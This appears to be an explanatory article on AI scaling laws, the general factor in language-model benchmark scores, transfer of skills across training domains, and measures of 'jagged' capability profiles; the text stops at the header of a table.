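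A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into its training. The usual measure of compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text, in tokens (words or pieces of words). Estimating such a law normally means training a series of models, which is expensive, and most public families have only three to five members. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used models that already existed. They collected 77 base models, meaning models without further training as assistants, from 21 families. The method has three steps:

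1. Extract the first few principal components from the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Three components captured about 97% of the variance.
2. Relate each component *S* to compute within each family *f*, using the straight line *S* = *θ*_f log *C* + *ν*_f. The slope *θ*_f and starting level *ν*_f can differ between families.
3. Predict performance on a new, more complicated task from a weighted sum of the components, using an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

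Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the component. If two model families both gain one point per tenfold increase, but the second scores half a point higher at the same compute, the second reaches any given level with about a third of the compute (10^−0.5 ≈ 0.32). In this framework, families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but the relationship between capability and performance on new tasks is the same for all of them.

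Within families, the straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component, even for unusual families such as StarCoder, trained on computer code, and BLOOM, trained on many languages. A straight line fits almost any handful of rising points well, so the high figure is weak evidence for the exact shape of the relationship, but the component clearly rises with compute. Ruan and colleagues also used models below the level of GPT-3.5 to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. They found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth curve, which they could estimate from small models.

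Later data confirm that compute mostly raises models' scores on the general factor. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of models with public parameters. The first three components of the models' scores captured about 95% of the variance. The best attainable value of the first component rose clearly with compute, while the best values of the second and third barely changed.

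### How much of the general factor is size

Kearns argues in a University of Oxford thesis that if the first component rises so reliably with compute, it may just be an indirect measure of model size. Earlier results also suggest this. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and in Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for 25% of the variance in the general factor.

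Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. The puzzles include detecting sarcasm, following a sequence of swaps and evaluating logical formulas. The average rank correlation between scores on different parts was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the variance of the first component fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34.

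The number of parameters therefore explains only part of the pattern. It is a crude measure, though, because it doesn't account for how much text the developers trained on or how good their methods were, so a recent small model can beat an old large one. Some of the remaining 0.48 probably reflects these differences, and some may come from the leaderboard's many near-copies.

An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance, and size accounted for 47% of the variation in it. Kearns considers this factor an artefact and proposes a "structured capabilities model", which puts size in its own place:

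capability = *w* × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Each model has five capabilities. Each capability has its own *w*, so some can grow faster with size than others. A weighted sum of the capabilities determines the score on each puzzle through an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing. As in any factor analysis, scores can also include errors specific to one puzzle, such as those caused by confusing instructions.

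With this model the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor only reflected size. But the S-shaped curve produced nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) without any information about size, so adding size to the equation did not cause the split. The puzzles also still have something in common after the split, since the factors can correlate with one another and all three still rise with size.

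A harder test is to predict scores not used in the estimation. Kearns left out one puzzle at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. The lowest 80% of scores on the omitted puzzle were used to learn how it related to those capabilities, and the top 20% were then predicted. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components of the kind Ruan and colleagues used, and 3.561 for size alone.

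The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 puzzles, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 18% of the time, and the difference in average error is not statistically significant. Most of that difference comes from a single puzzle about the order of events in time. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. The poor result for size alone is more informative, because if the general dimension reflected only size, size should have predicted the missing scores about as well as the components did. Its error was more than twice as large.

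### Which skills follow compute

A model can use more compute because it is larger or because it trains on more text, and these two changes don't help every skill equally. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates both effects for 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. In this framework, each family has its own starting level in four skills, and each model's skills also depend on the logarithms of its size and of the amount of its training data.

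| Skill | Effect of size | Effect of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Mathematics depends most on the amount of training text, and common sense depends most on model size. Following instructions depends only weakly on either, probably because developers teach it in a separate stage at the end of training. According to the equations, the best choice for mathematics with a budget of about 1.6 × 10²² operations is a very small model trained on 15 trillion tokens. For common sense, it is a model a hundred times larger trained on a hundredth of the text. Both results are at the edge of the range that Cai and colleagues allowed, so they are a better guide to whether to favor size or text than to the exact amounts.

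The families' starting levels in different skills also correlate. Starting levels in logic puzzles have a correlation above 0.5 with those in mathematics and with those in common sense. The equations already account for size and data, so some other difference between families must explain these correlations. One candidate is release date, which the equations don't include, because later families have better methods.

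Zhang and colleagues examined whether the performance achieved with a given amount of compute changes over time. For each level of compute, they estimated a performance limit that 98% of models should fall below. They estimated the limit in one period and checked it against models from the next, over four periods up to March 2025. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (a test of reasoning about long stories), the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On the hardest problems from MATH, more newer models than expected exceeded the limit. Instruction following also improved at first for a given amount of compute.

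For a small model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which requires more factual knowledge, the limit rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Some of both increases may reflect more training text, since these figures hold model size constant but not compute. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 further models, including releases up to March 2026, the old limits still held for most tests, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. A forecast based on compute alone would have been about right for knowledge and general reasoning but too low for mathematics.

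## One underlying ability or many separately trained skills

Compute alone underpredicts progress in mathematics, so developers can evidently push one skill ahead of the others. Yet most skills still improve together. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham (2025) describes two possible worlds that would explain this. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, which doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models with many skills, so developers work on all of them.

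AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks after learning only to predict the next word of ordinary web text.

### Why the correlations fit both explanations

Spearman's idea of a common cause fits into one line:

score = *λg* + *s*

Here *g* is a model's general ability, *λ* is the test's loading, and *s* is the part of the score specific to that model on that test. If the scores have a variance of 1 and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is *λ*₁*λ*₂.

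The equation works just as well if *g* stands for a developer's total effort, spread evenly over unrelated skills, instead of an ability. If differences in total effort contribute three times as much variance to each score as everything else does, any two tests correlate at 0.75, close to the median of 0.73 in Epoch AI's benchmark data.

Psychologists have long faced the same problem in studying people. Krakauer recounts that Spearman thought of the common cause as a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that overlap between the tests could produce the same correlations.

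Suppose the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If two tests each use half of the elements, about half of what one test uses also belongs to the other, and the scores correlate at 0.5. More generally, if the tests use shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *N* elements, they have about *Np*₁*p*₂ elements in common. If each element contributes a variance of 1, this number is also the covariance, because only the common elements make the two scores vary together. The variances are *Np*₁ and *Np*₂, so the correlation is

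*r* = *Np*₁*p*₂ / √(*Np*₁ × *Np*₂) = √*p*₁ × √*p*₂

This is Spearman's formula with √*p* in place of *λ*. Random overlap can therefore produce any set of positive correlations that a single common ability can, even if no element contributes to every test. In a language model, the elements might include understanding a long question, doing arithmetic or keeping track of earlier steps.

Mutualism, a theory that the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, starts from separate skills that help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more history, and knowing some history makes the next book easier. In a simplified version, each skill ends up at

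level = own limit + *m* × (sum of the levels of the other skills)

If ten skills have limits that are uncorrelated across people, and *m* is 0.075, any two of the skills will correlate at 0.50. For AI, mutualism would mean that training a model in mathematics, for example, also makes it better at programming, even though no single ability underlies both.

These explanations differ in what should happen when a developer changes one thing. Raising a common ability should raise scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading on that ability. Training some of Thomson's elements should raise scores only on the tests that use them. Under mutualism, training one skill should also improve the skills linked to it. In the contingent world, only the skill the developer worked on should improve.

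Krakauer examined the correlations that remain after subtracting the general factor. Krakauer argues that if the same benchmarks group together in every period, the grouping reflects how the models work, but if the grouping changes, it reflects which models happen to be in the table. Among four benchmarks, four of the six pairwise correlations kept the same sign from one period to the next, which Krakauer counts as evidence of a lasting structure. But all four were negative, and subtracting the general factor makes most correlations negative in any data. Given how many were negative in each period, at least four had to keep the same sign.

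### A second component that favours Claude

Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to look for signs of separate skills. To prepare the data, he kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with scores on at least eight of them. For models with several reasoning settings, he used the best score. He then transformed the scores to spread out percentages close to 0 and 100, and filled in each missing score with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores.

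The first component captured about half the variance, a smaller share than in the studies with narrower sets of tests. Its twelve largest weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of significance, and the rest looked like noise. These are the second component's largest weights:

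| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
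| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if, relative to its general level, it is better at agentic tasks, in which it takes many actions in sequence, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham showed the component's weights to a colleague, who said the component was simply Claude, Anthropic's model. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

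Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and invested less in advanced mathematics, and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one underlying ability determined performance on every task, they should have been. Burnham considers this slight evidence for the "contingent" world, in which a model's skills depend on what its developer chose to train.

This component mostly contrasts operating computers with understanding images, and the evidence that its low end favours mathematics is weak. The squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so each square gives that benchmark's share of the component. The four agentic benchmarks contribute 54%, the two visual ones 20%, and FrontierMath only 7%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are also among the five lowest-scoring models on the component, although both were much worse at mathematics than the reasoning models that followed.

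Filling in missing scores may also have influenced the result. Estimating a score from similar models makes benchmarks look more related than they are. Because models from one company tend to resemble one another, it can also extend a company's apparent strengths to models that nobody tested. A parallel analysis accounts for this only if its random tables have the same gaps, filled in the same way.

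Even a solid second component would not settle whether models have one underlying ability or many separately trained skills. A company could start with one general ability and add extra training in computer use, and its models would stand out on that component. The contingent world, where skills are trained separately, doesn't require a second component, since companies competing for the same customers would put the same effort into the same skills. The component does show that companies have different priorities and that these affect the scores. If skills were wholly separate, we might expect more such components, though the weaker ones would be hard to detect with so few models.

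Burnham agrees that the evidence is weak and suggests that developers' spending is a better clue. Developers spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if general improvement were enough. But that training may transfer to other tasks, so the spending isn't conclusive either.

### Factor models of individual answers

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed far more models in *AI Cartography*, using more than 4,000 entries from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used the answers to individual questions instead of total scores. The questions came from six benchmarks: IFEval (following precise instructions), BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest MATH problems, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. They drew many random sets of questions and fitted six structures to each set.

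| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of new answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor that acts through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

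RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the observed correlations. Lower is better, and 0.06 is a traditional upper limit. AUC is the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model, which fitted significantly better than every simpler structure on every set of questions. The version with correlated benchmark factors fitted slightly better still but predicted new answers much less accurately, which suggests that it had fitted noise in the data.

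Completely unrelated factors predicted new answers as well as the bifactor model did, because an AI model's answers to some mathematics questions help predict its answers to others, whatever the reason it is good at mathematics. Unrelated factors fail only to explain why the benchmarks correlate. A single general factor still reached 0.90, so predictions based only on an AI model's general level lose little accuracy.

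The bifactor model is the best of the six, but it still fits poorly, with a typical comparative fit index of 0.80 against a conventional minimum of 0.90. Flexible structures continued to fit well after the researchers shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so the benchmark labels explain only part of what groups of questions have in common. Hardy and colleagues also warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and nobody has checked whether this happens with AI.

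Hardy and colleagues estimated the effects of model size and training type on each factor together, allowing for differences between the people and groups who submitted the models. With ten times as many parameters, a model's general factor was 1.05 units higher and its factor for MMLU-Pro, which tests a lot of knowledge, was 0.52 higher. No other benchmark factor moved by more than 0.13. Instruction training had nearly the opposite profile and was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the IFEval factor and a small fall of 0.22 in the general factor.

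Size therefore acts like a common cause, while instruction following looks like a skill that developers train separately. The same training was also associated with a 1.03 drop in the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, which Hardy and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off. That estimate varied too much to rely on, with a reliability of 0.47 compared with 0.99 for the effect on instruction following. None of these effects comes from an experiment, and people who train models differently also use different data and base models, which may account for some of the differences.

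### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

All these analyses extract factors from differences between models, so the factors change when the models or the tests change. The ADeLe Team argues in a blog post that this is why one study of AI found three factors, another found one and Burnham found two. The team also thinks it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three abilities but very uneven strengths. Both claims can be true, however, if the factors are only the ways in which models differ from one another.

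In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead define the abilities in advance. They wrote 18 scales for rating how much a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two rate how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with example questions for every level.

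In one of the examples, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The method, called ADeLe, then works as follows:

1. A language model rates every question on all 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
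2. The AI model under study answers the questions.
3. For each ability, the researchers plot the success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more of some other ability. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. To predict success on a new question, a statistical program takes the question's ratings and an additional score for how hard the answer is to guess.

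A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale. Across the 15 models in the study, the program's predictions had an average AUC of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question also scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new tasks.

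*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the study resolves the argument about whether AI can reason, because the tests each side cites require very different levels of reasoning.

Good predictions don't mean that models have 18 independent abilities. Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate program to each model to predict which questions that model gets right. This depends largely on how hard each question is, which could be nearly the same for all models. They also found that six of the scales predict about as well as the full set. It would be better to compare their programs with one that receives only a single difficulty rating for each question, since any advantage over it would show how much the separate abilities matter.

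In the ability profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Their training seems to have improved skills that developers weren't targeting. The evidence on understanding other minds is limited, though, because only about 300 questions involved it, and developers may have included social reasoning in the training.

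### Whether training in one field improves others

Experiments avoid that uncertainty because the researchers choose the training. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. If mathematics and other fields depend on one ability, training on mathematics should improve performance in all of them.

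Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, first compared 18 publicly available models with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere, while eight of the 18 got worse even in the fields they had trained on. Given this spread, the average gap of 6.1 points between trained and other fields has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance. The median gap is only 2.5 points.

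Hu and colleagues then trained copies of the same small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from either mathematics, programming or knowledge-based fields such as law and medicine. Training in mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points but lowered the average elsewhere by 1.8, because clear losses on the knowledge-based tests outweighed gains in programming. Training in programming also lowered scores on the knowledge-based tests. Mathematics training doesn't always lower the average elsewhere, though. With a different base model, it raised scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

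Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used larger models and a wider range of tests. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks before and after. Some of the scores were:

| Benchmark | Qwen before → after (%) | Gemma before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
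| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen gained an average of 12 points on the four mathematics benchmarks and 3.4 points on the other 14. But most of that second gain comes from one reading test, CoQA, on which Qwen rose from 12% to 54%. CoQA compares the words of an answer with a short reference answer. Cheng and colleagues started from a version of Qwen that had no training as an assistant, so it may just have learned to answer in the right form. Without CoQA, the average gain outside mathematics is 0.5 points. Gemma gained 2.2 points in mathematics and lost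 1.1 elsewhere, also excluding CoQA.

The two models' scores also moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. A single ability that rises with mathematics training cannot explain this pattern. Wholly separate skills cannot explain the results either, because mathematics training would then not have raised Qwen's planning score by 12 points. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, since each model went through this training only once.

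The strongest sign of transfer came from adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data. Qwen rose to 46.2% on AIME 2024 with these problems, compared with 33.1% without them, and also did better on the other three mathematics benchmarks. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, with the same number of problems per step, so the one with programming presumably saw fewer mathematics problems. Mutualism or overlapping elements would predict this kind of link.

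Several other experiments fit this picture of transfer between neighbouring fields:

- *Programming and general reasoning.* In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), two small Qwen models kept or slightly improved their scores on BIG-Bench Hard and HumanEval after mathematics training.
- *Logic puzzles.* In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), mathematics training helped only marginally with programming and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.
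- *Six fields compared.* In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, programming and science gained from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and reading tables improved mainly with practice of their own.
- *Finished models.* *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) covers more than 20 models that are strong in mathematics. Some carried the improvement over to other fields and some did not.

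A study comparing six fields suggests that reinforcement learning in any field can improve models at mathematics, programming and science because it brings out the knowledge of these subjects, already substantial, that they learned from their original training text. If so, part of what looks like transfer is better use of skills that the model already had.

Cheng and colleagues found some direct evidence of this. They had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times, both before and after mathematics training, and sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, and only 13% of the later answers used a strategy that was missing from the earlier ones. On one programming problem, the original model used three approaches, and the trained model used one of them every time.

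In their mathematical model of this process, training on one subject makes certain strategies more likely in every subject. Performance on another subject improves if those strategies work there and declines if it requires strategies that training has suppressed. This can explain why the same mathematics problems helped one model and hurt another, since the two tended to use different strategies before training. It also fits the finding that, with 1,024 tries at each AIME 2024 problem, the original Qwen solved 90% of the problems at least once while the trained version solved only 83%, even though the trained version was twice as likely to succeed on a single try.

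However, a lower score does not necessarily mean that a model has lost a skill. When Cheng and colleagues instead trained Qwen to imitate another model's written solutions, its AIME 2024 score reached 63%, but its score on a science test fell from 42% to zero. A model that had only lost some of its science knowledge would still get a few questions right. More likely, Qwen stopped giving its answers in the format the test required.

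### The case for each explanation and a test

The best argument for a shared ability is that a larger model trained on the same general text is usually better at law, poetry and chemistry, without developers having to work on each separately. This rules out the strictest version of the contingent world, in which every skill needs its own work. It doesn't prove that there is one ability, since a larger model could also learn thousands of separate things a little better from the same text.

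The best argument for separate skills is that the benefits of targeted training spread little to other fields. Training a model on mathematics helps most in mathematics, often helps in programming, and has small or unpredictable effects on law, medicine and following instructions. But Hu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading companies' much larger training runs may transfer better. The evidence so far fits Thomson's idea of overlapping elements better than either extreme. On this view, general text trains most of the elements at once, and later training strengthens the ones that particular fields use.

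To test more cleanly whether models have one underlying ability or many separately trained skills, Burnham proposes finding a task unlike anything in their training and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. If models rely on one ability, those with the highest general scores should also do best on the unfamiliar task. If developers have trained each skill separately, the general score should predict performance poorly, because nobody has trained the skill this task needs. The test would not distinguish Spearman's explanation from Thomson's, because even a very strange task requires a model to read the instructions and keep track of what it is doing.

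It is hard to know which tasks are unfamiliar to a model, since developers rarely disclose what their models trained on. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known "unusual" tests are a biased selection. Researchers could avoid both problems by inventing tasks after the models are released, keeping them private, and choosing which ones to use before seeing any scores. They would also need to compare models of similar age and size, or the general improvement in newer and larger models could produce the correlation by itself.

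About 14 sufficiently independent models would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from zero with reasonable confidence. In the nearest existing result, Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between scores on visual puzzles and standard benchmarks. This points towards separate skills, but it is based on only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

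## How AI skill profiles differ from human ones

Scores on abstract visual puzzles differ between models and people, and also among models. Most people do well on these puzzles but score close to guessing level on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the opposite. This is compatible with a strong general factor, because that factor describes only how models differ from one another.

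### How a general factor and an uneven profile fit together

Suppose three models take two tests, and we express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The correlation is exactly 1, because every step up on one task comes with an equal step up on the other. A single factor therefore accounts for all the variance. Yet every model is two standard deviations better at task 2 than at task 1. Model C, for example, is only as good as the average person at task 1 but better than about 98% of people at task 2.

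Spearman's equation needs one more term to describe this:

score = *λg* + *d* + *s*

Here *d* is the models' average score on the task, relative to people, and *g* and *s* describe how each model departs from that average. In the table, *d* is −1 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. A correlation is calculated from deviations from each column's average, so neither *d* nor the gap between the tasks affects it.

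Even profiles guarantee a strong general factor, but the reverse isn't true. If every model were equally good at both tasks relative to people, the two columns would be identical and so would correlate perfectly. Nor does a strong general factor determine whether profiles become more even over time. Scores of (−2, −2), (−1, 0) and (0, 2) also correlate perfectly, although the gap between the tasks grows from zero to two standard deviations.

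Comparisons between leading models don't measure *d*, for the same reason. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On versions of the index limited to one subject, Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. These figures show that Astra is relatively better at mathematics than Fable 5.1, but not whether either model is closer to human experts in mathematics or in software.

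### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could surpass people at some hard tasks while struggling with apparently basic ones. Abstract reasoning needed far less computation than perception, a contrast that became known as Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) extends this theme to language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

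The term "jagged" comes from a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that how hard a task seems to people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, recalls in *The Shape of AI* that they called this the "jagged frontier". Toner says in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped to popularise the word. Toner gives the example of an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

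### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure jaggedness:

1. Choose a set of tasks and a group of people as the baseline.
2. For each task, subtract the human average *μ* from the model's score *x* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*. This gives a z-score, *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*.
3. Clip the z-scores at a limit *C*, such as 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't swamp the others. Anything above 3 becomes 3, and anything below −3 becomes −3.
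4. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across the *N* tasks:

*J* = √( ((*z*₁ − *z̄*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *z̄*)²) / *N* )

Here *z̄* is the average of the clipped z-scores. A model with the same z-score on every task has an index of 0, however far above or below people it is. The three invented models above all have an index of 1. People are uneven as well, but the method defines the typical human pattern as smooth.

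The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition scored out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, points | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025, z-score | 0 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, % correct | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 | 75 |
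| ARC-AGI-1, z-score | 0 | 1 | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two z-scores. It fell by 0.60 because Gemini improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics. Morris and colleagues chose the tasks to illustrate the method, and two are too few to establish a trend.

The tests' maximum scores also cause part of the drop. A perfect score on AIME is a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro could hardly have scored higher. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, however much better it was at one kind of problem than at the other.

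The choice of people for the baseline matters even more. The mathematics baseline comes from contestants who had qualified for the competition, while the puzzle baseline comes from a broader group. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME, so both models would probably hit the limit of 3 in mathematics if compared with them. Their indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26. The choice of tasks also changes the index. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took five mathematics tests and scored 1.99 on each, its index would fall from 1.50 to 1.12, because the puzzles would be only one task in six.

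Morris and colleagues suggest drawing the tasks from theories of human cognition, from lists of practical skills, or from data on how people use AI. They also suspect that very jagged AI will tend to complement workers, who can cover its weak areas, while smoother AI could replace them quickly once it is cheap enough. They have not tested this hypothesis.

### Generality up to a given difficulty

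Smoothness is not the same as generality, at least as one measure from 2021 defines it. This measure doesn't need a human baseline. It starts with a scale of difficulty and a curve showing how often an agent succeeds at each level. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, *Ψ*. A second number, the spread, measures how far the curve departs from a sharp step down:

spread = √(2*M* − *Ψ*²)

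*M* is the same area with each level multiplied by its difficulty. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

Suppose one agent succeeds at everything up to difficulty 5 and fails at everything harder. Its capability is 5, *M* is 12.5, and the spread is 0, so its generality is infinite. A second agent succeeds half the time at every level from 0 to 10. Its capability is also 5, but *M* is 25, the spread is 5, and its generality is 0.2. The two agents are equally capable on this scale, but only the first is predictable.

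The researchers who proposed the measure applied it to 48 people and 12 computer programs that continued or completed series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions solved some very hard series of that type but failed much easier ones with other patterns. These two programs had high capability but were less general than most of the people.

In another test, 496 people solved visual mazes, and no single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance. Some participants were still highly general, because they reliably solved the mazes up to a certain difficulty. This kind of generality is a property of one person or program, so it doesn't require a strong general factor across the group.

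Whether an AI's abilities look general or jagged also depends on how we measure difficulty. If we rated tasks by the computation they need, an AI that could do everything up to some limit would be fully general. It would still look lopsided to people because, as Moravec observed, crossing a cluttered room, which people find easy, takes far more computation than algebra.

### People and models on four axes

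In August 2026, a group of researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to include people. They started with a problem caused by giving each test-taker a single capability. A higher capability then means a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes. By this logic, if people beat a model at visual puzzles, they should also beat it at graduate-level science. But on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, specialists in the field 81%, and the best model 95%.

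The researchers therefore gave every test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has four positive weights, which set how much each ability counts, and a difficulty that the weighted sum must overcome:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *b*)))

The *θ*s are the abilities, the *a*s are the weights, *b* is the difficulty, and *c* is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a four-option exam. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. A version of the formula that required all of a benchmark's abilities at once didn't produce stable results.

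The data cover nine groups of people, including average people, skilled generalists, experts in a field, committees of experts, and top performers. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
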